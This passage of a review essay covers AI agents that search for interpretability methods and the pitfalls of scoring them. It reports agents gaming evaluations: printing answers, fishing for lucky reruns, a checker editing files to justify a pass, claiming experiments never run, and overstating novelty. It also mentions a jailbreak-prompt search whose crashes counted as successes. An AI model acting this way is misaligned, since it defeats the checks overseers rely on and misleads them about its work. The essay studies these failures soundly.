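The rise in accuracy also measures the whole loop rather than the phantom gradient alone. A capable agent might have guessed from the pattern of failures that the network needed a rule that works at every size. To test the tool separately, researchers could remove a known ability from a network and see whether the phantom gradient identifies it. They could also add the tool's highest-ranked candidates to one set of networks and randomly chosen candidates to another. Another of the company's experiments found that adding layers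 during training has a different effect from including the same layers from the start. That control is useful, but it doesn't test whether the tool chose the right program to add.

In a further experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it worked on. With a code layer that reads the model's hidden states, its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. If the test consisted of about 30 problems from each competition, the gain would be about four problems, so ruling out luck would take repeated runs.

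The phantom gradient is a stronger case of design than anything in CLIPPER, because the agent produced a procedure for reading a network, not just a result. It is less clearly an interpretability method, because it is meant to improve the network and the agent is the one using what it reveals, so a person may understand the network no better afterward. Each code layer is a program that people can inspect, unlike a layer of learned weights, but the surrounding network adapts to it in ways that nobody wrote down.

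### A circuit finder made of weights

A neural network can also learn an interpretability procedure without any coding agent. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a small network to find circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The network is called a policy because it chooses the next action in a sequence. It is not a language model and writes no code.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components. An existing method first ranks them by estimated importance, and the policy starts from the top 3,000. At each step it removes some of them, up to 30 at a time or all those leaving one component, or it stops. Khadka measures how well the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's predictions with

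f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the difference between the circuit's predictions for the next word and the full model's, and KL_cut is that difference when every connection is gone. A perfect circuit scores 1. The policy learns by trial and error from a reward that rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if f drops below a target.

Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours, all variants of three tasks, such as completing "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Khadka then applied the policy to seven new behaviours without further training. Earlier researchers had identified 44 of the components involved in six of these behaviours, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. Brief extra training on each new behaviour brought f to between 0.89 and 0.995. Policies that started from random weights trained more than twice as long, and their circuits were still typically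 1.65 times as large. This is good evidence that the first policy had learned something general about removing connections.

The policy is not yet a better way to find circuits. In a direct comparison, ACDC, an established method that tests connections one at a time, found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours. For one behaviour about pronouns, ACDC's circuit had 67 connections and the policy's had 390. ACDC needed an average of about 8,300 runs of GPT-2 per behaviour and the policy about 2,500, but training the policy took around 600,000. Even without the extra training on each behaviour, which takes another 40,000 runs, the policy would have to handle about a hundred behaviours before it used less computing than ACDC.

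Like the other search results, the policy is a procedure that works on new cases, so in that respect it meets the standard for a method better than a CLIPPER classifier does. But nobody can read it, so Khadka had to run experiments on it to find out whether it did more than follow the importance ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the connections it kept were ones that the ranking would have dropped from a circuit of that size, and deleting them made the circuit less faithful for nine of ten behaviours. So the policy has learned to recognise some important connections that the ranking undervalues, but we can't tell from the experiments how it recognises them.

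A reader can often get that answer directly from a method written as code. Claude's change to the sparse autoencoder takes a few lines, and a researcher who knows sparse coding can see which older algorithm it resembles, why a larger step might overshoot and where the published version has a bug. The same researcher could move the correction into a different autoencoder, but nobody can extract one good idea from the policy's weights. More training can adapt weights to a new behaviour, though, whereas code needs someone to edit it or another search. Weights can also hold a skill made up of many small judgements that would be hard to write as rules. For interpretability, however, they add work, because researchers then have to interpret the method as well as the model it is used to study.

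## When a better score means a better method

A search loop keeps whatever scores best, so a flaw in the score ends up in the result. The table compares the three main searches on this point and adds a fourth from *Pando*, in which Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code improve an agent that uses interpretability tools to predict other models' decisions.

| Search | What it could edit | What it optimised | Held-out tests | What went wrong |
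|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (Kramár and colleagues) | The probe's design and training code | A weighted combination of error rates | Separate test data, including jailbreaks | Lucky training runs; more missed jailbreaks |
| Sparse autoencoders (Chanin) | The autoencoder's design and training code | Match with the true features of one artificial dataset | None during the search | Possible over-tuning to that dataset |
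| Regression models (Singh and colleagues) | One Python class, including its printed description | Prediction on 65 datasets and answers to 43 questions | 157 questions and 16 datasets | Some models printed the answers |
| Tool-using agent (Zhong and colleagues) | The agent's code and prompts | Accuracy at predicting models' decisions about cars | 66 other models, two other subjects, and models that give false reasons | A quick test too noisy to rank variants |

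Held-out tests exposed the missed jailbreaks and the printed answers. The autoencoder search had no such test, so nobody knows how much of its gain is specific to the artificial data.

A search can also exploit a mistake in the scoring code. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve for a second task, writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring code counted the missing responses as successes. The team changed the code to count them as failures. They report that surprises like this were common.

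### Selection on noise

Even if the scoring code is sound, the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a search measures N equally good candidates, and each measurement has a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The probability that all N errors are below x is Φ(x/s)ᴺ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

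s · ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral is about 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.5 for N = 2,500. As an illustration, take an accuracy score with an s of half a percentage point. The table shows how much better than its true score the winner appears.

| Candidates | Average largest error | False gain with one run each | False gain with four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
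| 10 | 1.54s | 0.77 points | 0.38 points |
| 100 | 2.51s | 1.25 points | 0.63 points |
| 2,500 | 3.50s | 1.75 points | 0.87 points |

A search through 2,500 candidates would thus show a gain of about 1.75 points even though no candidate is better than any other.

Averaging four runs per candidate halves the false gain, because the average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. This takes four times as much computing, but averaging reduces the false gain even when the total number of runs is fixed. If the search uses its 2,500 runs to test 625 candidates four times each, the false gain is about 0.78 points.

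Retesting the winner on fresh data removes the false gain on average, since the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. This works only if the researchers retest a single winner, because retesting ten finalists and reporting the best adds a new false gain of 0.77 points.

Noise can also make a search reject better programs. Suppose luck added 1.75 points to the current best program's score, and the loop never measures that program again. A new program that is truly one point better can replace it only if luck adds at least 0.75 points to the new program's score, which happens about 7% of the time.

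In practice, candidates differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of t and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of s, then on average t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's apparent gain is real, or half when t equals s. All these figures are illustrative, because candidates in a real search build on one another and their errors may not be normally distributed.

The errors in Zhong and colleagues' search were much larger than half a point. Its quickest test used only four models, and the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another because the language models did not always give the same answers. The whole search raised accuracy by only about five points. Claude Code noticed the problem without help and switched to a test with 40 models. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Conmy noted that the last improvement in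 one set of results Karpathy published came from changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

Ordinary significance thresholds are too lenient for a search over many candidates. For example, Chanin's smallest reliable difference between two scores, 3.93s, is meant for one planned comparison. In a search over 2,500 equally good candidates, the highest-scoring one would beat the seed program by at least that much about a third of the time.

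### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A fresh test does not help if the score rewards the wrong property. Chanin suggests that a score for autoencoders should rise with true quality where that is known, improve during training, and barely change when someone repeats the test. It should also separate different designs and rank them the same way when someone changes a setting that should not matter.

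Existing tests are least reliable at ranking similar designs. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for four close variants. On several tests, the best of those four variants was different for each of three training seeds. This is a serious problem for search loops, which mostly compare close variants because each candidate is an edit of an earlier one.

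Artificial data with known features avoids some of this trouble, but the choice of measure and settings still matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on the benchmark that Claude had worked on. A Top-k and a BatchTopK autoencoder, with different numbers of active latents, both explained about 89% of the variation in the activations, but the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for Top-k and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka design did worst on this measure, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best on the same benchmark. The two studies measured similarity differently and used different training settings, so a search loop could have ranked the Matryoshka design best or worst depending on which study's measure and settings it used.

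### The case for downstream tasks

Another approach is to score a method by how much it helps with some other task. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post on interpretability research, argues that AI will probably automate the field by training against such downstream tasks. It assumes AI systems that match research scientists at leading labs on well-defined projects lasting about a month. The argument has three premises:

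- A successful interpretability method would let someone solve certain tasks about a model's behaviour faster than by studying the behaviour alone.
- People can write down enough of these tasks without first making progress in interpretability.
- Once the tasks define a score, finding better methods becomes an engineering problem on which more computing brings predictable progress.

One suggested task is to predict how well a model would do with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Brute force can supply the right answers once, and the search can then use them to score every candidate method. The post estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough.

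The proposed loop works as follows.

1. A research agent develops a method using a set of training tasks.
2. The method processes the target model once, without seeing the tasks used for scoring, and stores a description of it. Training a sparse autoencoder is a comparable step.
3. A separate agent attempts the scoring tasks with and without the method and its stored description.
4. The score rises with the improvement in performance and with the computing time saved.

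A probe built for one task should do badly, because the method does not see the scoring tasks in advance. The post also rules out language models as judges, since the search would fit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This excludes some of the safety questions people care about most, such as which inputs make a model behave badly, because a judge has to recognise the bad behaviour.

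The main weakness is that a method can be useful without helping anyone understand the model. The post counts any method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and beats behavioural methods. It gives a 5% chance to a complete translation of the network into understandable parts and 35% to a substantial but partial one. It gives 25% to a collection of task-specific tools that offer people no systematic insight, and 15% to methods that win without using the internals. The post therefore treats high scores as equally likely with and without a general account of the network, at 40% each, and leaves 20% for other outcomes. It suggests that penalizing the length of the stored description might prevent the less useful outcomes.

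A commenter objected that the agent in step 3 stays the same throughout, so a good method will get a poor score if the agent cannot use an unfamiliar kind of description. AuditBench partly supports this objection, since the agent there failed to use evidence that its tools revealed.

The published pseudocode chooses the winning method by its score on the "hold-out" tasks, which makes those tasks part of the search and inflates the winner's score. The post does call for separate training, validation and test tasks, but with 25 tasks that leaves only about eight for the final test.

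The second premise is hard to judge in advance. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, Claude tried overnight to improve activation oracles and similar tools but found no gain in a downstream prediction score. If no available method improves the score, a search has nothing to build on. Even a successful method might not cover the most important cases, such as the post's example of a model that schemes towards a goal over much longer periods than any input used in the search spans.

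### What internal access adds

A tool that reads a model's internals may look useful only because nobody tried the right prompt. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting information from a model by prompting it. Their benchmark, Pando, controls how much information a model gives when prompted.

They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy learned a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. In the car scenario, a copy might recommend buying only if the fuel economy is at most 32 miles per gallon. A third of the copies learned to give the true reason for each decision, another third learned to give a false reason that mentions only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned to give no reason.

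For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. It then writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 uses to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. The best achievable accuracies satisfy

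Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions. If the tool adds 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with margins of error of about two points.

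| Information beyond the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for matching decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

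Asking the model works best when it gives true reasons. When it gives false reasons or none, only the gradient methods, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, clearly help. In a separate analysis of the car models, whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most 2% of the variation in the autoencoder methods' scores. An autoencoder can show that the network represents a car's price without showing whether the price affects the decision.

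The program in the last row uses no internals, but it assumes, correctly, that the rule is a decision tree. When models gave false reasons, it did as well as RelP. RelP may therefore beat the ten examples alone partly because GPT-5.1 has difficulty inferring rules from examples. RelP is more clearly useful for finding the right fields. When models gave no reasons, the rules written with RelP scored 78.4 on a scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 68.0 for the tree program and 61.6 for GPT-5.1 with only the examples.

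Pando also favours gradient methods, because the task is mostly to identify which of ten labelled inputs matter. An autoencoder might do better on a question about a concept not named in the input. Even so, any claim that an interpretability tool is useful should include a comparison with plain questioning.

Claude Code's search shows why this comparison has to be fair. In 25.5 hours, it tried 78 variants for about $600 and produced an agent that beat RelP by 2.0 points on the car models it had worked on, 1.4 points on the other two subjects and 0.8 points on models that give false reasons. These gains are mostly within the margin of error. Several of the changes also had little to do with the networks' internals, such as instructing GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and to check its rule against every example. Those instructions might help just as much without any tool. Giving them to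 the version that sees only the ten examples would show how much of the gain comes from better interpretability.

### Checking what agents report

A score also doesn't show whether an agent has correctly explained its result. Claude once reported that an idea for sparse autoencoders had failed, but a bug had kept the code from testing it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) describes worse cases. Some agents claimed to have run ablations, which switch off part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes, but their code contained none. Others claimed to have tested causes with checks that could not do so. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given.

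Tan and a group mostly at the University of Chicago built a checker for such reports. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, call it MechEvalAgent. It runs on Claude Code and receives the research plan, code and data as well as the report. It then checks three things:

- whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree;
- whether the code runs and a new agent can reproduce the results;
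- whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

The agent that repeats the experiments cannot see the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions.

Bai and colleagues tested the checker on 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by human researchers. Over 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had a mismatch among plan, code, results and conclusions. In one project, an agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, but the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance, slightly worse than no circuit at all. In another, the agent had calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without saying so. The human projects had problems too, including missing code for published experiments.

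Human experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, but this fell to about 45% when it could not run the code or saw only the report. Experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

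The 51 extra failures may include false alarms. Each check ran three times, and one failed run was enough to record a failure. If a single run wrongly failed a sound project 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so about 14% of the time. The experts rated the checker's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one reviewer.

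In early runs, the checker also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent that evaluates research.

### Safeguards

Researchers can estimate the noise before a search by running the seed program several times. The formula for selection on noise then gives the gain that luck alone would produce. Researchers can also follow the routine from Zhong and colleagues' search, in which a four-minute test screened out bad ideas and a 35-minute test on 40 models decided which changes to keep. Claude Code ran the 66 held-out models only twice and did not use the results to guide its work.

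| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of each candidate | Much of the noise | Over-tuning to the test |
| A final test, used once | Selection on noise and memorised answers | Flaws that both tests share |
| A final test on a different kind of data | Over-tuning to one source of data | A score that rewards the wrong property |
| Measures outside the score | Losses such as missed jailbreaks | Problems nobody thought to measure |
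| Baselines that should score badly | Scores that require no understanding | Noise |
| An independent run of the code | Experiments that never happened | A poor choice of score |

The right baseline depends on the method. For a tool that reads a network's internals, the baseline is an equally well-prompted agent without the tool. For a printed description, Poché and colleagues recommend a text that reveals answers without explaining the model. For a new autoencoder, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training three versions, each with part of the autoencoder kept at or near its starting values.

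A final test takes the least work of these safeguards because it is a single evaluation. But it comes too late to fix a search that has optimized the wrong score for days, so researchers should run the baselines before the search begins.

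## How much the agents invent

Most of the ideas in the evolved methods existed before the agents used them. The agents' changes fall into four kinds.

| Kind of change | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Adjusts a setting in an existing design | Claude lowered k gradually while training a sparse autoencoder |
| Rediscovery | Arrives at something people had already worked out for the same problem | AlphaEvolve arrived at MultiMax, which the Gemini probe team had also found |
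| Transfer | Brings in a known technique from another field | Claude turned LISTA, a sparse coding method from 2010, into an encoder |
| New combination | Joins known parts in a way that nobody seems to have tried | Claude Code joined a linear model with bends to a hidden EBM in HingeEBM |

These kinds overlap because each depends on what people already knew. MultiMax would count as transfer if the team had not also found it, because text classifiers already used maxima. The LISTA encoder is partly a rediscovery, because interpretability researchers had tried a related algorithm in 2024.

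Tuning may turn out to be the most common kind of contribution. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin expected a lot of automated research to end up as "a fancy hyperparameter sweep", or search over settings. Chanin thought that might be good enough if it was cheap and occasionally found something useful.

### What would count as a new kind of method

A new kind of method would let researchers answer a question they could not answer with existing methods, or change what they try to explain. Sparse autoencoders changed what researchers try to explain when they were first applied to language models, by shifting attention from single neurons to learned directions in the activations. A probe that takes a maximum instead of an average may work much better, but it still tests whether the activations show a certain property, as earlier probes did.

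None of the three main searches produced a new kind of method in this sense. Their rules made one unlikely, because an agent that thought of a different way to study networks could not have submitted it. AlphaEvolve had to produce a probe that gives each prompt a number. Claude had to produce latents that the benchmark could match with known directions. The agents at Microsoft had to write a class that fits data, makes predictions and prints itself.

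The best candidate for an invention is doubleAI's phantom gradient, which measures what a network lacks, while probes and autoencoders detect what it contains. But related methods are older. Cascade-correlation, an algorithm from 1990, adds units to a network one at a time and chooses each by how strongly its output correlates with the network's remaining errors.

### How often agents' solutions are new

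There are too few interpretability cases to estimate how often agents have new ideas. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a larger set of solutions in *Beyond Final Scores*. Their 36 tasks involved training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing code for graphics processors, not interpretability. But like the searches for probes and autoencoders, the tasks had a working program to start from, an automatic score and a time limit.

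Seven language models attempted each task three times. Li and colleagues kept each model's best attempt at each task, which gave 252 solutions, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories. Solutions in the largest category, 111 of them (44%), stacked several known techniques on a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) were new approaches, and 16 exploited a weakness in the evaluation.

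Each of the three new approaches came from framing the task differently, and none introduced a new basic technique. For example, when Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video, it rebuilt the task around estimating how the picture moves.

The 1.2% figure may be slightly too low, because people checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled as new. It also does not show that agents are less original than people on these tasks, because Li and colleagues did not sort the expert-written reference solutions in the same way, and skilled engineers also mostly combine known techniques.

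### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with human researchers. The task was to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, rather than to interpret them. The comparison is still relevant because the agents had to design the training methods themselves, and because the interpretability searches include no comparable test against outside researchers.

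The system worked on one kind of behaviour at a time.

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each read the summary and the latest results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers.
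4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and disqualified the method if the model's general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agents shared their results and started again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

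closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. If one benchmark does not improve at all, the score is zero.

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The top method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

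For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

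The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, though, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Running the check even once might have allowed a researcher to fix the problem. The agents also benefited more from luck, since the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above its true value, compared with about 1 for the best of four. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. A closer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals.

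In another experiment, 30 runs each started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea did not help.

The agents seem to have relied on that research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from the sycophancy task, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an earlier paper. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with editing the direction in the activations that controls refusal, a direction interpretability researchers had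 already discovered.

Despite this reliance, the agents' methods were no less original than the human ideas. A language model rated novelty for two of the behaviours, apparently out of 100.

| | Human ideas | Agents' best method | Agents' best method when they had to be novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

In the runs behind the last column, an agent could test a method only if the judge rated it novel enough. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can therefore move away from familiar approaches when required to, but the judge is a language model and may rate a familiar idea as novel because its description is unusual.

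### Agents against a published technique

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gave a less favourable result in October 2026. It tests whether agents can find a training technique as good as one that people published too recently for the agents to have seen. This is not an interpretability task either, but it tests directly for new ideas, whereas most of the other experiments reward any change that raises the score.

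Owen and Bye describe the first version, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Owen and Bye lower that to 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The method also seems to have copied techniques that Sol already had access to.

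Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The same practice accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found among 1,601 methods. In their reports, the agents described their own mechanisms at length, even though these mechanisms had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work they had built on. An agent's report is therefore poor evidence of what is new in its method.

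Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did not match its result either. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial reconstruction. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even an agent that was given the paper did not match the original result. So besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble making a known idea work.

### Improving a program and building one

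*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between improving an existing program and writing one from scratch. Its tasks came from scheduling, routing, cutting and loading, not interpretability. But like an interpretability method, the result of each search was a reusable program, which the researchers tested on problems the agents had not seen.

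In the scheduling task, a program chooses the order in which jobs pass through a line of machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. In the travelling salesman task, it looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The table shows how much worse the solutions were, on average, than the best known ones. All the results are for unseen problems, larger than those the agents had practised on.

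| Average gap to the best known solution (%) | Scheduling | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-written program | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| The same program with one setting changed | not tested | 0.0143 |
| Best of four agents | 0.45 | 0.0144 |
| Worst of four agents | 1.08 | 0.0734 |

On scheduling, every agent cut the gap by nearly half or more. Their improvements appear even larger on the travelling salesman problem, but a simple change to the original program gave a lower average gap than any agent's version (second row). The original program keeps a population of 300 candidate routes and combines them, and the change reduced that population to 100. The agents had beaten this change on the practice problems, but they did not beat it on the unseen ones. GPT-6 Astra, which did best on the practice problems, did worst on the unseen ones, mainly because of two very large maps.

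Without this control, the agents' edits would have looked like a major advance in algorithm design. An evolved interpretability method should likewise be compared with a version of the old method with carefully tuned settings.

When the agents had to write complete programs from scratch, they beat the human-written programs on scheduling but fell far behind expert programs on the travelling salesman problem, glass cutting and truck loading. The agents still knew the standard algorithms from their training, so they mainly lacked the accumulated work of making those algorithms fast and reliable.

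### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how hard it was to improve on the starting point and in what counted as success.

| | Alignment failures | InnovationEval | Algorithm design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Small models with plenty of room to improve | A strong training method | Existing programs, some of them from competitions, or none |
| Size of the step | Published ideas were enough | The task asked for a new technique | Anything from adjusting a program to writing one |
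| Human comparison | Ideas the researchers could not test | A successful published technique | Finished programs, with or without adjustment |

A lack of computing time does not explain the poor result on InnovationEval. Each agent there had 3,000 hours available, while the agents working on alignment failures used only about 75 hours of training per behaviour (150 methods at half an hour each). Their short runs and clear benchmarks let them try many methods and quickly drop the ones that failed.

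A weak starting point makes large gains easier. Lv and colleagues also gave agents a glass-cutting program based on a competition winner's, and the best agent reduced waste on the practice problems only from 5.96% to 5.86%. The interpretability searches began with more room to improve, since the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks and few people had worked on the autoencoder benchmark. Similarly, a commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* said that Karpathy's loop seemed mostly to adjust settings, perhaps because many more people had already worked on training language models.

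The choice of human comparison matters just as much. SDPO is a technique that worked well enough to publish, and nobody counts other researchers' failed attempts. An agent could fall far short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher with the same problem and budget. Conversely, the agents that beat 28 researchers might not have done so if the researchers had been able to run experiments.

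Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were no longer the newest models when the results were published.

### Whether recombination is enough

The optimistic view is that research mostly requires combining known ideas, and that agents make this easy. Human researchers have often made progress in interpretability this way, for example by drawing on sparse coding to develop sparse autoencoders. One commenter on Chanin's post saw great value in having language models search published papers for workable ideas that never caught on, especially ones that improve results when combined. The novelty ratings in the alignment study also suggest that the methods researchers propose when given a day may be no more original than an agent's.

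If easy recombination were enough, though, discoveries should be arriving faster. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) looked for a speed-up in public records from several fields, not including interpretability. By August 2026, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the rate of finding optimisations had not changed dramatically. Search loops for interpretability methods are most like optimisations, because they improve an existing program's score. The note covers only public discoveries, so it would miss any that AI companies have kept private.

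The pessimistic reading is that interpretability lacks concepts that recombining existing methods cannot supply. For example, every concept in Claude's autoencoder benchmark is a direction. A search on that benchmark can find the directions more accurately, but it cannot discover that some concepts take another form, because a method that represented those concepts correctly would not score higher. Li and colleagues warn that optimising the same score harder may produce more shortcuts rather than better research.

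This objection is convincing for searches with a fixed score, but less convincing as a claim about what agents can do. The agents in the interpretability searches were never asked for a new concept, and a human researcher improving the same score would probably have made similar changes. The three new approaches among the 252 solutions came from seeing a task differently, which is at least a small version of what interpretability may need.

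An interpretability version of InnovationEval would test the objection more directly. Researchers could choose a method that introduced a new concept after the agent's training cutoff, give the agent only the observations that had puzzled people before then, and see what it proposed. They could not use a score based on the new concept during the search, because that would reveal the answer.
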